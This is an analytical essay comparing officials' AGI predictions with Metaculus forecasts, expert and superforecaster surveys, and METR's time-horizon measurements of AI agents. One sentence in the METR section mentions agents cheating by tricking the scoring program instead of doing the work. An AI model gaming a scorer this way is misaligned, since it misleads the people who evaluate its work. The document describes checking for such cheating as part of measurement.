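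The November forecast is also conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, whereas Metaculus forecasters have to allow for regulation, war and lack of money. If a government pauses AI development in 2027, Metaculus forecasters will have been too early, but the AI Futures Project's forecast will not apply. This difference and the robotics test may explain part of the gap between 2027 and April 2030.

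### How the group's own predictions turned out

AI 2027 made enough checkable predictions for a partial test. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with events. It expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means progress as fast as in the scenario. The combined figure was about 0.65.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the group's forecast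 and 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had actually published, which contained an error.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, the same events would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors preferred a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030, to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

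They later raised the grade to about 75%, then to between 70 and 90% in August 2026. They also recorded misses. The scenario described the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that this had not happened.

Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, objected that the 65% figure rested mainly on measures only distantly related to practical ability, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that uplift had made only 17% of the predicted progress. One of the scenario's writers replied that revenue measures real-world usefulness and had since overtaken the prediction. The reply has some merit, since customers rarely pay billions for a product just because it scores well on benchmarks. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and available computing power, and the critics were right that the average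 hid a large shortfall in uplift, the measure most relevant to the scenario's plot.

The grading shows that progress in 2025 was moderately slower than the group predicted, though the group still did better than most of its critics expected. The grading can't show that the AGI dates are right, because the scenario's boldest claims are all about 2027.

### Objections to the Metaculus questions

Many people who distrust these medians object to the criteria. Some find the general AI question too strict as a measure of office work, since a system that could do every desk job would still fail if it could not build the model car. Others find it too lenient to capture what most officials mean by AGI, because none of the four tests requires weeks of independent work or an original discovery. The second complaint seems more common. In Manifold's prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question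 too weak?*, traders put the chance that the system that meets the criteria will not deserve to be called AGI at 76%, though the number means little because only seven people had traded.

The test has also become easier. The copy of the question that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026 requires an average of 90% on the exam questions and no longer mentions a minimum of 75% in every subject. The earliest and latest forecasters in the series were therefore answering slightly different questions. The effect on the median is probably small, because the car task and the two-hour Turing test look harder than the exam questions.

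A more awkward clause lets either question resolve on a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system meets the criteria. AI companies could therefore help decide the outcome of forecasts that are supposed to check their optimism. For the weakly general question, a panel of the question's author and two experts can rule on disputes, which limits this risk.

Self-selection is a more serious problem. Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who choose to forecast AGI are likely to find it plausible. The recency weights make this worse during a surge of attention. One commenter on the six-year drop of April 2022 noticed that about 60 new forecasters had joined within days, enlarging the group by a fifth. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated at the same time, the formula would have given the newcomers more than four-fifths of the weight. The median might then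 have fallen by six years without anyone changing their mind. The commenter could not tell whether this had happened, and the published median isn't enough to determine it.

Metaculus forecasters also respond to news of other forecasts, so their forecast and the AI Futures Project's are not independent. The Metaculus page of December 2026 lists the project's November post among the top factors affecting the general AI question, and the median date shifted earlier by almost seven months in the six weeks around the post's publication.

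The remaining objection is that nobody has ever scored a forecast of AGI. A commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* wrote that no one had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an unprecedented event. Metaculus has a good record on shorter questions. Its community had a *Brier score* of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. This is the average squared error of the probabilities, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% would score 0.25. But most of those questions concerned ordinary events within a year or two.

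Near-term AI questions are a closer test of AGI forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so their AGI dates are at least linked to predictions that can be checked. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Because these errors point in opposite directions, they give no clear reason to move the respondents' AGI dates earlier or later.

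The Metaculus medians are also inconsistent with each other. A third question asks how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. In October 2025 the median was 32.8 months, which, added to the median date for weakly general AI, gives July 2030. The median date for a general AI system, which must be able to pass an exam and build a model car, was June 2033. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence about three years before general AI.

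Adding medians is not strictly valid, because when both forecasts have long late tails, the true median of the sum is later than the sum of the medians. Also, only 332 people had answered the third question, against about 1,800 for the others. Still, three years is a large gap for these two problems to explain. By October 2026 the same sum gave January 2030, ten months before the general AI median, so most of the contradiction had gone. The October 2025 median was the latest in two years and makes von der Leyen look most reckless, but it also fitted worst with the community's other forecasts.

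## How official dates compare with surveys of researchers and superforecasters

People chosen for their knowledge of AI or their forecasting record expected AGI much later than the Metaculus community, which anyone can join. In October 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that could do every task, and in spring 2026 a panel of experts gave 2050 for AI that could do almost all desk work. If those dates are right, Ben Buchanan and Ursula von der Leyen expected AGI far too early. But similar groups have underestimated AI on several questions that have since been resolved, so officials who disagreed with them were not necessarily wrong.

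### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has published results from surveys in 2016, summer 2022 and October 2023, which asked nearly the same questions. In 2022 it wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors held much the same opinions as the full sample, so widening the sample made little difference.

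The table shows the respondents' combined forecasts of when HLMI and full automation of labour would be feasible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about AI systems that might have welfare of their own, gives the numbers of people who answered the HLMI question.

| Survey | Answers on HLMI | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
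| 2016 | 259 | – | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the same period, the dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved earlier by an average of only one year. If researchers had based their HLMI dates on when AI would gain the abilities it requires, the two shifts should have been more similar. The larger shift may partly reflect the general excitement of 2023.

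The 2023 survey closed two days before Rishi Sunak's speech on AI, so officials could not have seen its results by then. The most recent figure available to his speechwriters came from the 2022 survey. AI Impacts first published that figure as 2059 and later recalculated it as 2060.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Katja Grace wrote on 30 July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* They do not seem to have appeared since, and the journal version of the 2023 results, published in October 2025, does not include them. So when Buchanan and von der Leyen spoke in 2025, the newest published AI Impacts figures were more than a year old.

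Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, which is normal for such a large mailing. AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting only enthusiasts by paying respondents and saying little about the subject in the invitation. Of the 2,778 respondents, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This suggests that the survey did not attract mainly enthusiasts, but also that most respondents, though experts on AI, had given little thought to the question. Sarma and colleagues note that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually hopeful about it, a bias that a higher response rate would not remove.

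The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked a different question for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (March 2025). Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports Gary Marcus's doubts about language models, but it isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect someone to find the missing ideas in time for AGI by 2035.

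### How the answers become one date

The 2023 survey's headline figure of 2047 was calculated from many responses and need not match any one of them. Each respondent supplied three points on a curve of probability over time. Half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half were given periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for the probability of HLMI within each.

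The estimate depended heavily on the question format. Researchers who supplied the years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who supplied the probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the combined estimate of 2047.

They then fitted a *gamma distribution*, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers. A curve with only two parameters generally cannot match all three exactly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But the group result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points.

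The method of averaging matters more. For each year, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities from all the researchers' curves. Suppose one researcher is sure that machines will be able to do every job by 2080 and another is sure they won't. The mean is 50%, which neither believes. Adamczewski found a similar split in the forecasts of full automation of labour for 2080 and 2100, with one cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%. The researchers near 0% also keep the mean below 80% until 2843.

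Adamczewski prefers to use the median researcher's probability for each year and to pool the questions on tasks and occupations. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, so 2073 is best treated as a second defensible answer from the same data. More usefully, he suggests showing how far the researchers disagreed. For automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%. They seem not to have noticed this disagreement, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI.

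### Why tasks and occupations differ by 69 years

The gap between 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations has several possible causes besides the earlier questions about particular jobs. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some respondents to the occupations question may have allowed for war or economic collapse. They also had to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could do, which would prompt them to think of obstacles. After testing the questions, Grace and colleagues write in their preprint that they also suspect people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", and may imagine employers actually replacing staff, even though the question tells them to consider only feasibility.

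None of these explanations obviously accounts for a gap of seven decades. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys, so it is not a quirk of one sample. Psychologists call it a *framing effect* when people answer the same question differently depending on how it is presented. Such effects can be larger when the subject is unfamiliar. In one experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

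Articles that cite the 2023 survey and give a date usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for occupations. Some papers also misreport details. *Futures with Digital Minds* gives the 2022 median as 2050, although the 13-year shift it reports implies 2060. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. A minister's staff who relied on such summaries could repeat their errors about the date or the event being forecast.

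### The LEAP panel and its "rapid progress" question

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to avoid some of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. The institute chose the sort of experts policymakers would consult: computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute writes precise criteria for deciding each answer and rewards accuracy, whereas AI Impacts paid people only for taking part. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90.

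LEAP also has a selection problem, since only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's recruitment lists had completed a survey. Adjusting for age, experience, employer and links to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, changes the results little. *Introducing LEAP* found statistically significant differences between groups of experts in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry.

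The panel's first widely quoted result concerned three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops cancer cures on its own. In November 2025, the institute announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. It contrasted this figure with the forecasts of AI company leaders, several of whom expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

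But the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, compared this to an election forecast. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

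The same problem can be put in a formula. If a panellist gives rapid progress a probability *p*, expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it does not, the right answer to the institute's question is

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

This equals *p* only if everyone on the panel will recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody will see it when it doesn't happen (*a* = 1 and *b* = 0). A panellist who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, with *a* at 80% and *b* at 17%, should also answer 23%. The published figure is therefore compatible with quite different beliefs about AI.

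Connacher Murphy, one of the LEAP researchers, agreed within days that the results should mention the "best match" wording, but defended presenting them as probabilities. To its credit, the institute corrected its report within three weeks, by 2 December. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard thanked the blogger titotal, who had persuaded the institute of its mistake and explained it at length a few days later in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

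Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumes a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Without a scenario in which AI stagnates, panellists might treat considerable progress as the minimum. Murphy replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This disagreement is hard to settle without asking similar people a differently worded question. Either way, a later question that asked about AGI directly is a better source for the panel's view of it.

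### The AGI question of spring 2026

LEAP asked that question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI for this question as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The forecasts were for the year in which more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system existed.

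The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive this century, so leaving out that condition makes them seem to expect AGI sooner than they do. They gave a 20% chance that it would not arrive this century, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 was 80% × 50%, or 40%. Their overall chance was 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between the median and the upper quartile. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different answers, but they are better than 2050 for a comparison with Metaculus, whose forecast does not assume that AGI will arrive.

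### Why the panels and Metaculus disagree

In March 2026 the Metaculus median for general AI was September 2032. That was nearly two decades earlier than the LEAP experts' date of 2050 and about 25 years earlier than their overall median.

The definitions explain part of this, though each is stricter than the other in some ways. Metaculus requires a robot to assemble a model car, which LEAP does not. But a system could pass all four Metaculus tests and still be a poor barrister, editor or hospital manager, and under LEAP's definition, failing in even one desk occupation would mean it was not AGI. LEAP also requires the system to be a commercial product under a price cap, and a majority of the panel to recognise it. People who argue about whether current systems count as AGI may still be arguing years after a system meets the definition.

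Forecasts also depend heavily on who is surveyed. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, recruited 421 people around the start of 2025, mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior, with a high estimate of the risk from AI. Their median forecast for HLMI, using the same core definition as the AI Impacts survey, was 2030, 17 years earlier than the median of the published researchers in that survey.

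Some of that difference must come from the roughly 15 months between the surveys, when AI improved a great deal. But the Metaculus median moved by only a few years over that period, so most of the 17 years probably comes from who took the surveys. People who follow AI news closely enough to fill in a forecasting survey for fun tend to expect AGI soon, and the same self-selection probably affects Metaculus. The survey can't show whether they expect AGI soon because they know more about recent progress, or follow the subject because they already believed AGI was near.

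Incentives and effort probably explain less. LEAP's reward for accuracy encourages care on questions about next year, but it can do little for a question about 2050, which nobody will be able to score for decades. Metaculus points have the same limitation. Effort differs because a LEAP expert answers the AGI question as one of several in a sitting, while a keen Metaculus forecaster can return to a single question after every major release. Metaculus forecasts therefore respond faster to both real progress and excitement.

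The LEAP panel changes its views slowly. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

### How the panels' forecasts have turned out

LEAP's forecasts for programming and mathematics have mostly been too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Their median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Progress that experts had expected to take five years therefore took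 weeks. The jump was smaller than the scores suggest, however, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved only one each but three between them.

The panel also underestimated how quickly the time horizon of AI agents would grow. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In less than three weeks, the longest horizon had grown by 84% of the increase that experts expected over more than eight months.

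Their longer forecast looks even worse. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means the horizon doubles about every seven months, and at that pace it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 was closer to the trend. An expert might have had a reason to expect a slowdown, but the figure for Mythos suggested the opposite.

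In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that a model had scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, which is harder than the first three. Experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median chance given for this happening by 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

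The panel may nevertheless get a good score for 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland says that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says so. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before AI was used on them. A similar delay would push the decision on the Riemann hypothesis to about 2033 and make "no" the correct answer for 2030. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

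The AI Impacts survey had no such rule, so its forecast is easier to judge. In 2023, the researchers surveyed gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a problem of this kind within 27 years, but it took three. The small group forecasting on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but gave more than a one-in-four chance of a solution before 2030. That question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

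These examples are biased towards forecasts that were too low. Fast progress can show by 2026 that a panel's forecast of a 2030 score was too low, but we can't know that the forecast was too high until 2030. The AI Digest survey is a fairer test because all its questions had the same deadline, the end of 2025. The table shows the results for four of its benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
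|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These enthusiasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified, by seven points. They did less well outside the benchmarks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in hacking, 65% in autonomy and 30% in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their Brier score on these three questions was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to prove much. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but only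 about 0.6% did.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the 2025 results slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Someone can also predict next year's test scores accurately and still misjudge how much those scores matter for doing every job.

The record therefore gives good reason to think that LEAP's experts and the researchers surveyed in 2023 underestimated the pace of progress, at least in programming and mathematics. It doesn't show how much earlier their AGI dates should be, because the abilities AI still lacks may lie in other areas, such as managing people or handling physical objects. Their forecasts are still a good measure of what an official would have heard from a wide range of experts, but a poor basis for declaring an official's date wrong.

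### Which official dates look early

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is the best of these sources to compare with what officials said between 2023 and 2025, because LEAP did not ask directly about AGI until 2026. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and Adamczewski reads a 20% chance by 2031 from the same forecast curve. Drawing straight lines between these points gives a rough probability for each official date.

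| Statement | Date | Researchers' chance of HLMI by then |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | End of 2026 | Just under 10% |
| Buchanan, March 2025 | January 2029 | About 15% |
| Companies' hopes in the UK discussion paper, October 2023 | 2030 | About 18% |
| Laboratory experts in the UK's Annex A, October 2023 | 2028 to 2033 | 13% to 24% |
| Surveys cited by the House of Lords committee, February 2024 | 2035 | About 28% |

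Buchanan's date falls well before the researchers' lower quartile of about 2034, which counts as strong evidence that he was ahead of them, although Metaculus forecasters gave his date a 41% chance. Von der Leyen was further ahead. Both were describing something easier than HLMI, which includes plumbing and surgery, so the researchers would presumably have given better odds to what the two officials actually predicted. But no plausible adjustment for that difference would bring von der Leyen's prediction that AI would "approach human reasoning" in 2026 close to what most researchers expected in 2023.

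The House of Lords committee cited a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, little more than a third of the chance researchers had given in October 2023. AI Impacts published the researchers' estimates in January 2024, only weeks before the committee's report, which was probably too late for the peers to use them. The committee's figure was out of date compared with both the researchers' estimates and Metaculus, but only by months.

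In August 2025, the White House advisers' views were much closer to expert opinion than to Metaculus forecasts. Sriram Krishnan doubted that AGI was imminent, which is consistent with a panel's estimate eight months later of only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. But he also said that events had effectively disproved imminent AGI, a stronger claim than the panel would have made. Even the cautious researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

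Lord Ranger told the House of Lords in February 2026 that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045. The researchers' median of 2047 was close to his range, as was the superforecasters' conditional estimate of 2047 a few months later. But he was wrong to say "most", because the researchers' answers ran from a few years to several centuries, and no survey had found a majority of them within any six-year period.

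## How official dates compare with measured capability

By November 2026 the best AI models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, up from under four minutes when Rishi Sunak gave his speech on AI in October 2023. AI has also settled famous problems in mathematics, so Ursula von der Leyen's prediction that it would "approach human reasoning" in 2026 has come true in at least one sense, though not for the full range of paid work. Ben Buchanan's date of January 2029 is more than two years away, and the measurements can't show whether he will be right.

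### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, first measures how long tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person barely changes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took most of the original tasks from two existing collections and added 66 short ones of their own.

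An AI agent then attempts every task, usually six times. METR's staff check the attempts for cheating, such as tricking the scoring program instead of doing the work, and fit a curve to the results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 80%, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a *b* of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

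A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds vary from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

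The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to rely on an agent, and it has lagged well behind the 50% horizon. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), models needed about 14 months, or two doublings, before they could do at 80% what they had previously done at 50%, which is a fourfold gap in task length. By April 2026 the gap was about eightfold, with the longest 50% horizon at around 12 hours and the longest 80% horizon at 1.5 hours. Some of this gap may come from the curve used to estimate the horizons. METR (2026) warns that its two parameters are too few to fit short and long tasks separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

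### An hour in 2025, a week in 2026

METR published its first results on 19 March 2025. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about one hour, meaning it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people about an hour. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The trend from GPT-4 to newer models became steeper because GPT-4 did worse on the new tasks than on the old ones, while most newer models did better.

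The table puts the revised estimates, and two later ones, beside official statements from the same period.

| Official statement | A leading model at the time | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech and the British papers, October 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| House of Lords committee, February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
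| Buchanan's interview, March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Von der Leyen's budget speech, May 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Sacks's and Krishnan's posts, August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Section 1535, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Lord Ranger's speech, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
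| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours | – |

METR first published this series on 19 March 2025, so earlier official statements could not draw on it. These include the British papers, the statements by the House of Lords committee and the US-China commission, Matt Clifford's action plan, von der Leyen's speech in Paris, and Buchanan's interview, which came out 15 days before the series. Von der Leyen's staff could have read METR's results before her budget speech in May, and the White House advisers could have read them before their posts in August, though METR's published figure for GPT-5 was then only 2 hours 17 minutes.

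The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the new model was already much of the way to 24 hours. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the collection and the estimate's uncertainty interval was very wide.

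In May METR added a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The update of 20 November therefore included much longer tasks, as well as some with no clear right answer. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal gives the doubling time on the original chart as roughly four months, but the original figure was seven months.

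METR's figures for individual models are less certain than its trend. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January collection, and METR estimated the length of the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the doubling time as well.

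A 2.3-fold error amounts to 1.2 doublings, so it shifts dates by only four months at the latest pace and eight at the original one. Errors in the doubling time shift them much more.

### From an hour to a working month

Someone who had read METR's results in March 2025 could have worked out when AI would complete tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, the figure that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses in its own projection. The number of doublings from one hour is

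log₂ 167 ≈ 7.4.

The doublings would take 52 months at seven months each, ending in mid-2029, or 30 months at four months each, ending in September 2027. Kwa and colleagues' own estimate was within five years, or by March 2030.

So far the faster trend has fitted better. Twenty months after March 2025, the horizon would have been about seven hours if it had doubled every seven months, and 32 hours if it had doubled every four. The reported figure was about 40 hours. From there, a working month is only two doublings away, and would be reached in July 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months or in early 2028 if each takes seven. At those same rates, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2028 or early 2030.

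These dates are for a 50% success rate. An employer could usually hand over a month-long task at 80% reliability. If that level continues to lag by three doublings, models would reach it about 11 months later at the fast pace and 21 months later at the slow one.

*The Customer Is the Builder* also gives ranges for its projection, calculated by repeatedly redrawing the sample of models. It notes that these ranges leave out any uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks, and that the dates hold only if the trend continues. METR has looked for a slowdown in the growth and found no sign of one. However, a curve that will later flatten looks much like an exponential in its early part, so the absence of a slowdown so far is weak evidence about the later dates in the projection.

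### Why a month-long horizon is not AGI

None of these dates is for AGI, because METR's tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points. A field whose horizon is 64 times shorter than that of software is six doublings behind. That is a lag of almost two years if horizons double every 3.6 months, or three and a half years if they double every seven months.

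METR also bases its task times on people who know little about the project, much like new employees or freelancers. Someone who has spent five years on a codebase might finish a "two-hour" task in 20 minutes. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program can score the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole work rather than relying on automatic tests. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical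 arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work is far larger than most forecasters assume. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. His figures imply that the horizon inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes. He adds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

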